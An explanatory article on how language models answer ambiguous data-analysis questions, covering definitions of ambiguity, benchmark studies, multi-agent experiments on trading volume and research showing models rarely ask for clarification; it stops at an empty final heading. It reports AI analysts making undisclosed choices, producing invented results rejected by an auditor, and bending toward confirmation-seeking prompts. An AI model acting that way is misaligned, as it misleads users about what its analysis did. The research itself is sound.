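# How language models answer ambiguous questions in data analysis

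## What makes a question about data ambiguous

A user can give a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, a spreadsheet or access to a database and ask a question about the data in ordinary language. The model turns the question into a calculation, usually by writing a short program or a database query, then runs it and reports the result. Many of these questions are underspecified, meaning they omit something the calculation needs, such as the period or the formula for a measure. The model then has to choose a reading of the question. A reading is one complete way of turning the question into a calculation, with a particular measure, set of data, period and method. A question is ambiguous when it has at least two reasonable readings that can give different results on the data.

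In an invented example, a bank manager gives a model the records of two branches and asks, "Which branch has the better efficiency ratio?" Last quarter, branch A spent 30 and took in revenue of 50, while branch B spent 33 and took in 60. Over the past twelve months, A spent 110 and took in 200, while B spent 150 and took in 240. A made 400 loans in 200 staff hours during the quarter and 1,500 loans in 800 hours over the year. B made 450 loans in 250 hours during the quarter and 1,900 in 950 over the year. The manager hasn't specified a formula or a period. The ratio could be spending divided by revenue or loans per staff hour, and either could be calculated for the quarter or the year, so the question has four plausible readings.

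| Reading | Branch A | Branch B | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over revenue, last quarter | 30/50 = 60% | 33/60 = 55% | B |
| Cost over revenue, twelve months | 110/200 = 55% | 150/240 = 62.5% | A |
| Loans per staff hour, last quarter | 400/200 = 2.0 | 450/250 = 1.8 | A |
| Loans per staff hour, twelve months | 1,500/800 = 1.875 | 1,900/950 = 2.0 | B |

Lower is better for cost over revenue, and higher is better for loans per hour. All four calculations are correct, but two favor each branch. If the manager specifies only the measure or only the period, either branch could still be the answer. Real figures will seldom split this evenly, and when every reading favors the same branch, the missing details don't affect the answer.

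### Competing definitions of one term

Although the branches are fictional, people do disagree about what "efficiency ratio" means. Bankers generally use it for costs as a share of revenue. The *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2024), a statistical report by the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), takes noninterest expense (salaries, buildings and other running costs) and subtracts the amortization of intangible assets, which is the gradual write-down of things like a customer base bought in a takeover. It divides the result by net interest income plus noninterest income, so a lower value means a more efficient bank.

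The FFIEC, the joint examination council of American bank regulators, uses a different formula for its ratio of the same name. Its *Noninterest Income and Expenses* (2026), part of the guide to its bank performance reports, leaves the amortization in the costs. It also adjusts tax-exempt interest upward, to what a taxable investment would have had to pay. Suppose two banks each have revenue of 100 and no tax-exempt income. One has costs of 62, of which 4 is amortization from a takeover, and the other has costs of 60 and no amortization. The bank that made the takeover ranks ahead of the other under the FDIC formula, with 58% against 60%, but behind it under the FFIEC formula, with 62% against 60%.

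Even one regulator's wording varies. The FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* (2025) put the ratio at 56.2% for the first quarter of 2025 and described it in passing as noninterest expense divided by net operating revenue, without mentioning amortization. Anyone who used that description as the full formula would get a slightly different number. The period also differs, because the FDIC figure covers a single quarter while the expense total in the FFIEC guide runs from the start of the year.

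Outside banking, efficiency more often means output for a given input, so higher is better. Britain's Office for Value for Money used the term "technical efficiencies" for getting more output from the same input, or the same output from less. Loans per staff hour is a measure of that kind. It would not be an odd choice for a bank either, because the FFIEC guide lists assets per employee on the same page as its efficiency ratio. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this mix-up and the missing time period as common failures of language models.

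### The formal definition

The most exact definition of ambiguity comes from research on text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in the database language SQL. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, adapt theirs from earlier work by Floratou and others. Take a database D, and let Q be the set of all non-equivalent queries that someone could write for it. Let f be a function that assigns to each question s the queries in Q that are valid translations of it. The question is ambiguous if f(s) contains at least two queries:

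|f(s)| ≥ 2

The number of distinct readings a question has can depend on how "non-equivalent" is defined. Saparina and Lapata call two queries non-equivalent if their results differ in more than layout. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the results would differ in some possible state of the database. Suppose each of the four readings of the branch question becomes a query that returns only the name of the better branch. With the figures in the table, the four queries give only two distinct results, A and B, so the first definition counts two readings. The looser definition counts four, because for any two of the queries, some set of figures would make their results differ.

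The question is ambiguous under both conditions, but the two conditions can disagree. If branch B had spent 130 over the year instead of 150, its annual ratio would have been 54.2%, and B would have won on cost over revenue in both periods. Once the manager had said that this was the ratio they meant, the missing period would not have changed the answer that day. For a single question, an analyst could reasonably ignore the missing period. For a report that somebody reruns every quarter, the looser condition is safer, since the two readings may give different answers on next quarter's figures. Some differences between formulas never affect a ranking under either condition. Revenue over cost is the inverse of cost over revenue, so it always picks the same branch as long as the manager knows whether a higher or lower ratio is better.

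Sullutrone and colleagues add a third input to the function, a body of outside knowledge K, such as a company's own definitions. If K contains the bank's formula and its usual reporting period, the branch question has only one reading left. More knowledge can also create ambiguity. They give the example of a university whose notes define a student's performance both as the average grade and as the average grade weighted by course credits. A bank would create the same kind of ambiguity by giving a model both regulators' guides.

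The main weakness of the definition is that it takes f as given. Someone has to decide which queries are valid translations, and the formula treats a reading that nearly everyone would intend the same as one that hardly anyone would. Sullutrone and colleagues leave a version with probabilities to future work and use a practical check when building their test questions. Several language models write a query for each supposedly ambiguous question without seeing the intended readings. If most of the queries match one of those readings, the researchers treat that reading as dominant and discard it. The check is easy to run, but it detects agreement among models. If most models take "efficiency ratio" to mean cost over revenue, the check would register that reading as dominant even in an office where half the staff mean loans per hour.

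### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

An unanswerable question has no valid query, so f returns the empty set. If the manager wanted to know which branch had happier customers and the records held no survey, no interpretation of the question would make it answerable. Sullutrone and colleagues give the example of asking a university database for a department's administrative staff when it holds only students, teachers and courses. The model should explain what data are missing, because the user can't solve the problem by clarifying what they meant, as they could with an ambiguous question.

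The line between ambiguous and unanswerable questions is partly a matter of convention. Sullutrone and colleagues class "List the students in my department" as ambiguous because there is one valid query for each department and the user can say which applies. They class a request for letter grades as unanswerable if nobody has recorded how the numbers convert to letters, although a user who knew the conversion could supply it in a sentence. Earlier, in *Did You Ask a Good Question?*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2020) counted ambiguous questions as one type of unanswerable question, alongside small talk and requests for information the database did not hold. They still wanted the system to treat ambiguous questions differently, by pointing to the unclear part and asking the user about it.

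### Where the gaps lie

Most omissions that matter in everyday data analysis concern a few things. The examples in this table continue the invented case of the two branches.

| What is missing | Question | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Which branch is more efficient? | Cost over revenue, or loans per staff hour |
| Period | How much did branch A spend? | 30 last quarter, or 110 in twelve months |
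| Population | How many loans did we make? | All loans, or new loans without renewals |
| Threshold | Which loans are large? | Those above a fixed sum, or the top tenth |
| Aggregation | What was our average efficiency ratio for the year? | Mean of the two branch ratios (58.75%), or total cost over total revenue (59.1%) |
| Ties and missing values | Who were our three best loan officers? | Three names, or four if two people tie for third |

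Many everyday words require these decisions. Zhang and colleagues point to "name," which is ambiguous in a table with separate columns for first and last names, and to a "good" movie, which needs a cutoff that the user has not given. "Small bank" also needs a definition. The FDIC takes five steps to define a community bank, one of which involves an asset limit that rose from $250 million in 1985 to $2.17 billion in 2024. The agency's policy for aggregating ratios is to divide the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators, which gives large banks more weight. A model that averaged the banks' individual ratios would be calculating a different measure, even if it used the same name.

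Grammar can also make a question ambiguous. "What activities does each gym offer?", an example from Saparina and Lapata, could call for a separate list for every gym or for the activities that all the gyms have in common. They stress that such a question is ambiguous only in relation to a particular database, and in this case the gyms must share an activity. Similarly, without the columns for loans and staff hours, the manager's question about the branches would have two readings instead of four.

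Saparina and Lapata exclude missing values and output format because they study ambiguity in language. For someone who needs a number, though, missing values are also a source of ambiguity. Suppose branch B's costs and revenue were spread evenly through the year, but its cost entries for three months were missing. A program that divides the recorded costs by the full year's revenue gets 112.5 over 240, or 46.9%, which makes B look more efficient than A, at 55%. A program that also drops those three months from the revenue gets 112.5 over 180, or 62.5%, and A stays ahead. The manager could not have discovered this choice by rewording "efficiency ratio".

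### Omission as cooperation

Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, think that asking people to write more complete questions reflects a misunderstanding of how people communicate. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They also cite the information scientist Nicholas Belkin, who argued that people looking for information often cannot specify what they need, because the need arises from what they do not know. On this view, it is normal for a question to be incomplete, with the user stating what seems necessary and expecting the system to work out the rest.

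Convention fills in some of the details that a question omits. "The highest mountain", for example, usually means the highest in the world. Users may also leave a choice to the system. Someone who asks for the "relationship between" two columns may be content with either Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares rankings. Both are defensible, and there are few sensible options. Other gaps can't be filled by convention or a reasonable choice. "What is the average temperature?" omits the location, and there is no natural default. Gomm and colleagues call such queries uncooperative. They call a query "unambiguous" only if the user's own words and convention are enough to narrow it to a single reading.

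Users sometimes omit details on purpose and leave the choice to the system, and a system that asked about every unstated detail would be tiresome to use. But the model has only the words of the question, so it can't distinguish deliberate delegation from an oversight. The bank manager may be happy with any sensible measure, or may work in an office where "efficiency ratio" has meant one thing for twenty years and not suspect that another meaning exists. In that office, a local convention fills the gap, but the model has no information about it. Gomm and colleagues met a similar problem in their own study, where experts who labeled questions often disagreed because they knew different fields. Gomm and colleagues still want systems to disclose the choices they make, so that the user can step in, and to consult the user when a gap can't be resolved.

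### How common ambiguous questions are

Gomm and colleagues examined 15 benchmarks, which are standard question sets for scoring models, to find out how many of the questions have a single reading. Ten involve answering questions from tables, two test text-to-SQL and three contain longer data-analysis tasks. The researchers took up to 500 questions from each and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label them on five points: the entities, the time frame, the domain (such as a place or an organization), the goal and the method. A question had to pass on all five to count as unambiguous. A human expert then reviewed the labels for 148 questions and corrected the errors. GPT-5's verdicts agreed closely with the corrected ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.866, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), probably partly because the expert saw the model's labels first.

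Few questions in the benchmarks were unambiguous. The share was particularly low in DA-Eval and DA-Code, two collections of complex analysis tasks. Many questions specified the procedure but not the data. Yet most of these benchmarks accept only the one answer that their makers count as correct. Gomm and colleagues conclude that the scores don't separate the ability to calculate correctly from the ability to guess the intended reading.

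The finding does not apply directly to a person with a file open. Gomm and colleagues studied systems that must first find the right table among a vast number, and they told GPT-5 to imagine a researcher who had access to every table in the world and could not ask anything. A question about "the dataset" was therefore judged unclear in time frame and domain, although its meaning is plain to someone who has just uploaded one. This setup inflates the amount of ambiguity, but other features of the study lead it to understate ambiguity. Many benchmark questions, especially in complex analysis, use column names or stored values that ordinary users would not know, so those users' own questions will presumably be vaguer. The labeling rules also allowed a question to omit the period where the latest data seemed the natural default. The branch question could be labeled unambiguous under that rule,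 even though "latest" could mean the latest quarter or the latest twelve months, which end on the same day.

Evidence about real users is thinner. It shows that they regularly ask ambiguous questions, but not how often. Sullutrone and colleagues write that a "substantial fraction" of user questions are ambiguous or unanswerable, but they give no percentage and do not separate the two. Gomm and colleagues likewise refer to a "large share" of ambiguous queries in real text-to-SQL systems. The most specific figure comes from Saparina and Lapata, who cite 2023 work by Wang and others in which ambiguity accounted for more than half of one text-to-SQL system's failures. This is a share of failures, not of all questions. If a system failed on a fifth of its questions and ambiguity caused half of those failures, ambiguity would have caused failures on a tenth of all questions. The share of questions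 that are ambiguous could be much higher, because a system can guess the intended reading and answer correctly.

### What a model can do about it

A model can respond to the manager's question in four broad ways. It can make a silent choice, replying "Branch B" without saying that it had to choose between readings. It can include a stated assumption, as in "Branch B, taking the ratio as cost over revenue for the last quarter." It can give several answers, one for each reading, as in the table above. Or it can ask the manager a clarifying question before it calculates anything.

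Sullutrone and colleagues consider a clarifying question the ideal response to ambiguity. Gomm and colleagues would let the system make more of the choices itself, provided that it discloses them. A model can also combine these options, and may have to in the case of the two branches. If it asked only which measure the manager meant, the manager's reply would still leave A and B equally possible, so the model would also have to ask about the period or say which period it had assumed.

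## How a model settles on one reading

A model that neither asks for clarification nor states an assumption still has to choose a reading, and it does so while writing the program, often in a single line of code.

### From question to code

Suppose a user uploads a table of stock trades and asks, "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Each row holds the time of a trade, its price and the number of shares. The software around the model typically combines the question, the column names and a few sample rows into one piece of text. The model then continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far.

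The program has to calculate a total for each day, either the number of shares traded, with `sum(size)`, or the money that changed hands, with `sum(price * size)`. People in finance use "volume" for both. The column names show that both sums are possible, and the sample rows show what the values look like, but neither shows which sum the user needs. The model writes one of them, and the program stores the daily totals in a column with a name like `daily_volume`. The trend calculation uses that column, and the written answer says that trading volume rose or fell, which could refer to either sum.

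An agent, which runs its own code and reads the results, can rewrite a program that crashes or returns missing values. But both sums run without trouble, so the agent gets no error that would prompt it to reconsider its choice between them. Many models also write some reasoning before the code. The model may then make the choice in a sentence such as "I'll use dollar volume," which the user may not see.

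### The probability of each reading

A short formula describes the outcome. Let q be the question along with everything else in the prompt, a an answer, and r a reading. The chance that the model gives answer a is

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

The first factor is the chance that the model adopts reading r, and the second is the chance that it gives answer a once it has adopted r. The sum covers all readings because different readings can lead to the same answer. The prompt belongs in q because the available data limit the plausible readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) also makes this point.

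Suppose a question has two readings with different answers, and the model adopts the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Whichever it adopts, it calculates the answer correctly 95% of the time. A user who meant the second reading gets the right answer 38% of the time (0.4 × 0.95), ignoring errors that happen to produce the right answer. If the model always calculated correctly, the figure would rise only to 40%.

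How often each reading appears also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, the model will adopt the first reading every time, provided the choice comes down to a single token. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the first reading will appear in about 60% of runs. Setting the temperature, T, between 0 and 1 gives a result in between. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31.

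The proviso about a single token matters because a reading's probability can be split among several first tokens. Suppose the first reading could begin with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, while the second always began with a fourth token, at 0.4. Software that took the likeliest token would always produce the second reading, even though the first was more probable overall, at 0.6.

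Neither always taking the most common reading nor sampling one solves the user's problem. Suppose 60% of the people who ask a question mean the first reading and 40% mean the second. Always taking the first would suit 60% of them. Sampling the readings in those proportions would suit 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Always taking the first is better on average, but it gives the other 40% the wrong reading every time.

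The probability of each reading also depends on what the model knows. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) illustrates this with a question about *The Jungle Book*, the title of more than one film. A model that knows two of the films can connect the question with two answers, but a model that knows only one gives the other reading a probability of effectively zero, even though the question is just as ambiguous. In the paper's experiments, larger and more capable models tended to recognize more of the valid answers.

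### Signs of ambiguity inside the model

The formula describes how often each result would appear if someone ran a model many times. It doesn't imply that the model holds a list of readings and weighs them against each other. To find out whether it does anything like this, researchers have to look at the activity inside the network.

There is some evidence that models register ambiguity. *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, includes a test on four open models with 4 billion to 35 billion parameters. It compares the network's activity after a bare question with its activity after the same question plus the missing details. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and a question's position along that direction indicates whether something is missing. The signal appeared toward the top of the network in all four models. Because the bare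 question is also shorter, this comparison alone can't fully separate the effect of missing information from the effect of prompt length. In a second test, which is less open to that doubt, a simple classifier could also identify the type of ambiguity in the two larger models. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) used similar classifiers and found that small groups of neurons could carry a signal of ambiguity.

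*Trick or Neat* (2025) found less when it plotted models' internal activity for ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. The activity formed clusters, but no clear direction uniquely marked ambiguity. The results may be compatible, because *Trick or Neat* studied sentences with more than one linguistic meaning rather than questions with a missing detail. Its plots also show the largest differences in activity, so they can miss a smaller signal that a classifier can find.

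None of this work shows that a model represents the separate readings. A network could encode that a question about volume is incomplete without representing dollar volume and share volume as two candidates. Information about the ambiguity also doesn't have to affect the answer, so a model could have it and still write `sum(size)` without asking which volume was meant.

### One question, 150 agents

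The most direct evidence about how models choose comes from Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same data and the same six questions. A hundred copies used Sonnet 4.6, and 50 used the more expensive Opus 4.6. The data contained more than 7 billion rows of trades and quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. Each agent explored the data, wrote and ran its own code, and reported an estimate of the average change per year. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from each other because some had read other agents' work in trial runs. All the agents had identical instructions, so differences between copies of the same model came from sampling.

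One of the six questions was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars, and their median estimate was growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares, and their median was a decline of about 4.6% a year.

Both results can be correct because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by the price, and SPY's price roughly doubled over the period. In a made-up example, 100 million shares traded in a day at $200 give a dollar volume of $20 billion, and 70 million traded at $400 give $28 billion. Share volume falls by 30% while dollar volume rises by 40%.

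Agents that chose the same measure produced nearly the same estimates. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the estimates, was 0.25 percentage points in the dollar group and 0.11 in the share group. Across all 150 agents it was 10.69, the distance between the two groups' medians. The choice of measure accounted for 95.4% of the variation. A follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), reports that all 150 volume estimates were statistically significant. Someone who read only one report would have seen a clear trend, but its direction would have depended on which agent wrote the report.

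The agents agreed much more closely about the quoted spread, a measure of trading costs that the instructions defined as the gap between the best asking price and the best bid. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, by a median of about 6.2% a year. Most of the remaining variation came from whether an agent fitted the trend to the spread itself or to its logarithm. The results for all six questions were as follows.

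| Subject | What the instructions gave | A main difference between agents | Interquartile range (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | The word "volume" | Dollars or shares | 10.69 |
| Price impact | A general description | Impact of individual trades, or a ratio of price moves to volume | 10.34 |
| Realized spread | A definition, but no rule for averaging trades | Equal weights, or more weight for larger trades | 5.28 |
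| Market efficiency | A benchmark, but no measure | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 2.43 |
| Intraday volatility | A general description | Trend in the level or the logarithm | 0.54 |
| Quoted spread | A definition | Trend in the level or the logarithm | 0.43 |

Gao and Xiao conclude that the largest disagreements came from questions that left the measure open. This fits volume and the quoted spread well, but it fits the other rows less well. The instructions defined the realized spread, yet the estimates varied widely, partly because the definition did not cover how to average the trades. The instructions described volatility about as loosely as price impact, but the agents still agreed on volatility, so their agreement may reflect a shared habit more than a precise question.

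Execution decisions, the smaller choices within a program, can also reverse a result. Among the agents that used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency, the median estimate was +1.6% a year for those that took absolute values and −0.6% for those that kept the signs.

More complex analyses leave more room for such decisions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified the exact quantity to estimate and ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three data sets. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of them for problems such as invented results. The rest still disagreed, and on one question, about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The AI analysts had included different control variables, used different types of regression and combined survey years in different ways.

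### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

The two Claude models tended to choose different methods. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation, which tests whether one price change helps predict the next. All 50 Opus agents chose the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over short and long intervals. Gao and Xiao call these stable preferences "empirical styles."

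The models also differed in how they measured volume. Gao and Xiao later ran the same test on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using two of its models, and nearly all of those agents counted shares.

| Agents | Chose dollar volume | Chose share volume |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| OpenAI Codex | 1 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

The overall split of 90 to 60 matches the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the earlier example, but neither Claude model had those probabilities on its own. The split depended on how many copies of each model Gao and Xiao ran. With 50 Sonnet agents and 100 Opus agents, the same rates for each model would have produced about 105 reports of growth and 45 of decline.

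The choice isn't arbitrary in the sense of being random. Anyone who knows which model is answering can predict it to some extent, and sometimes almost with certainty. Nor is either measure unreasonable. The choice is arbitrary because it has nothing to do with what the person asking wanted. If w is the reading that the person has in mind, and nothing in the prompt hints at it, then

P(r | q, w) = P(r | q)

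An investor who cares about the flow of money and an exchange operator who cares about the number of shares could type the same question, and both would have the same chance of getting each reading. In this experiment, four in five Opus agents would have given the investor dollar volume, but only one in 35 Codex agents would have. Codex would have been the better choice for the exchange operator, though neither person would have had a reason to know this in advance.

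A default can still suit most people if the model has learned it from the way most people use a term. Gao and Xiao similarly argue that models have read papers that use each measure and that the variation between agents reflects real disagreement in the research literature. That may explain why both measures appear, but it does not explain the proportions well. Two models from the same company probably learned from much of the same literature, yet one chose autocorrelation 87% of the time and the other never did. Neither model came close to the split among human finance teams in an earlier study, where 37% chose autocorrelation and 63% chose the variance ratio for a similar question.

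Hints in the prompt change how likely a model is to choose a given reading. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was implausible, which made a modest difference. Instructions to look for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most skeptical ones, depending on the data set. A model can respond to anything the user writes, even an unhelpful hint about the desired conclusion, but not to a definition the user never mentions.

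### What review and examples changed

Gao and Xiao also tested whether feedback would bring the agents' results closer together. Two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored each report and wrote comments, and the agent then revised its work. Across the six questions, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point a year. But the changes went in different directions, and the interquartile range for volume stayed at 10.69.

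One would expect this if the reviewers lacked the same information as the agents. A reviewer can find a coding error or a poor choice of regression, but cannot tell from the data or the report which kind of volume the person meant. The reviewers did tend to give higher scores to reports that used dollar volume, the more common choice.

In the last round, every agent received the five highest-scoring reports and could revise its work again. Two of the five used dollar volume, two used share volume and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Seventeen agents ended up counting trades, which none had done at first, and only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Estimates within the dollar and share groups became even more alike, but the overall interquartile range was still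 10.69.

The agents converged when most of the examples used the same measure. Four of the five top reports measured price impact trade by trade, and the share of agents that did so rose from 56% to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since the agents also switched when the examples contained no reason to prefer one measure. The near-unanimity on price impact was therefore no better evidence of what the question meant than the original split was. Examples could also increase disagreement. On market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, but they calculated it in different ways, and the interquartile range more than doubled.

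### Whether the choices were silent

The agents in this experiment had instructions to propose a measure for each question, explain it briefly and give the formula. Anyone who read a report that followed those instructions could find out whether it used dollars or shares. A user who types only the question into a chat window can't count on getting that information.

Still, a reader can't tell from a formula that another measure was reasonable or that it would have reversed the trend. The instructions did not ask for alternatives, and Gao and Xiao do not report how many agents mentioned one. Their experiment is strong evidence that the choice varies for reasons unrelated to the user, but it doesn't show how often a model makes the choice without mentioning an alternative.

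Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) study disclosure more directly in *ForkSCOPE*. Their system compares the code of AI-written analyses with the accompanying reports, and they call a decision silent if it appears in the code but not in the report. They found measurable gaps between the code and the reports. Because their definition covers every execution decision, including minor ones, a report could name its measure clearly and still omit many decisions about filters or missing values.

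### Human analysts diverge too

Like language models, people reach different results from the same data. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Silberzahn and others, in which 29 teams examined whether soccer referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds that a darker-skinned player would get a red card ranged from slightly lower than for other players to almost three times as high. In a 2022 study by Breznau and others, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Balaji and colleagues note that the decisions and other factors identified in that study left about 95% of the variation in results unexplained. In the volume experiment, by contrast, a single decision explained about 95% of the variation.

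In a 2024 study by Menkveld and others, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) gave the same assignment to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and obtained 158 sets of results. Because the data were confidential, the model had to settle on its readings of the assignment without seeing any of the trades. It wrote code from the instructions and a description of the data, and the researchers ran that code on their own computers.

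The model's choices varied much less than those of the human teams. To estimate the trend in market efficiency, the model fitted a straight line to the measure over time in all 158 runs. Only 36% of the human teams did so, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. About a third of the teams removed or adjusted extreme values, but the model never did. Other OpenAI models made similar choices.

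Despite these habits, the model's estimates did not always agree with each other more closely than the human teams' estimates did. Their interquartile range was clearly narrower than the human teams' on three of the six hypotheses, similar on two, and about five times as wide on the remaining one, which was about the types of orders that clients placed. On the more complex hypotheses, the model's typical estimate also tended to differ from the human one.

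Volume was ambiguous in this experiment too, but the ambiguity hardly mattered, whereas in the SPY experiment it had reversed the trend. One hypothesis concerned clients' share of trading volume, which the analyst could measure in euros or in number of contracts. Among the runs, 80 used euros and 78 used contracts, while 70% of the human teams used contracts. The choice made no difference to the median estimate, because the price appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a share and largely cancels out.

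Huang and colleagues call any systematic difference from the human results an "AI error", but they take no position on who is right. Some human choices were worse. For example, the model avoided averaging daily relative changes and then scaling up to a year, which can severely bias the estimate downward. In discussion slides on *AI “Errors”*, O’Donovan (2026) adds that vague instructions may partly explain the differences. He also questions the comparison, because repeated runs of one model are more like one person judging the same case on different days than like 164 separate teams, so some of the reduction in variation is to be expected.

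Human teams may make better use of feedback than models do. In the 2024 study, the interquartile range of the teams' results shrank by 47% over four stages of review and revision, and Gao and Xiao note that each stage contributed. In Gao and Xiao's own experiment, AI review alone barely reduced the spread. But the two experiments used different data and mostly different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

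Human researchers don't reliably disclose their choices either. In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao had AI agents reanalyze ten published studies using many defensible combinations of methods. The published papers seldom discussed the choices most capable of overturning their conclusions.

The objection is right that the ambiguity lies in the question and that people face it too, but one model may answer the same question for millions of people. Human analysts have varied habits, and one who works with the person asking may know what the term means in their office. If a widely used model nearly always counts shares, as the Codex agents did, then people who want dollar volume but don't say so will probably get the wrong measure, and asking the model again will seldom reveal the problem.

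## Why models answer when they could ask

A model that gets the question about trading volume could reply, "Do you mean dollars or shares?", but models seldom do this. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that users in chat logs initiated clarification significantly more often than assistants did, whereas in conversations between people both sides did so at similar rates.

A model may answer an ambiguous question instead of asking for clarification because it fails to detect the ambiguity, or it may detect the ambiguity and answer anyway. To fix the first problem, developers have to make the model better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, while the second requires changing what the model does after it detects ambiguity.

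### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguous questions and how they respond to them. It used AmbigQA, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked which questions have several readings and recorded the answer to each reading. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film version the person means. Su and Cardie gave 1,000 of the questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. In one run the models responded to the questions, and a separate model, GPT-5 nano, checked whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In another run the models judged whether each question was ambiguous.

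When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the ambiguous questions, most models did so more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than 5%. GPT-4o had the largest gap, recognizing 80% of the ambiguous questions but asking for clarification on 0.5%, or roughly three out of 575.

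Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity but don't show that they do. The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. The table gives results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
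|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

In the sample, 57.5% of the questions were ambiguous. Of those GPT-4o called ambiguous, only about 64% were. For Qwen2.5-14B the figure was 58%, so its verdict was nearly uninformative. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most clarifying questions, but it asked them slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

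In some of these false alarms, the annotators may have missed a second reading of the question. But AmbigQA also includes versions of the ambiguous questions rewritten to leave only one reading, and GPT-4o called 65% of those ambiguous too, so missed readings can't be the whole explanation. The test's instructions may also have contributed, because they defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts." Almost any question meets that definition if the reader is imaginative enough.

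Models have similar trouble with ambiguous sentences. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight open models could tell if Chinese sentences were ambiguous. The best, DeepSeek-R1, was right 66% of the time, while a far smaller classifier trained for the task was right 95% of the time. The classifier may have learned some quirks of the dataset, but its score suggests that models can learn to distinguish ambiguous text from clear text.

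If GPT-4o had asked whenever it would have called a question ambiguous, it would have interrupted users on 62% of the clear questions. That is a reasonable defense of answering without asking, but it doesn't justify asking about almost none of the ambiguous questions, particularly for models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose judgments of ambiguity were somewhat informative.

### When the data are already there

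In a further test, Su and Cardie gave the models Wikipedia passages related to each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%, and no model's rate rose.

Su and Cardie suspect that the passages acted as a superficial cue that the question could be answered. With the passages, GPT-4o labeled 62% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80%. But the share of clear questions it mislabeled as ambiguous fell further, from 62% to 36%, so it became better at telling the two apart. By the same measure, nine of the ten models improved. The models asked fewer clarifying questions even as their judgments improved, which makes it harder to blame the lack of questions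 on poor recognition.

In data analysis, a table is always present and may discourage questions in the same way, although Su and Cardie did not test tables. As with trading volume, the program will run no matter which reading the model picks. The comparison isn't exact, because a passage often contains one answer while a table supports many calculations, which should make the other readings easier to see.

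### Newer models on data tasks

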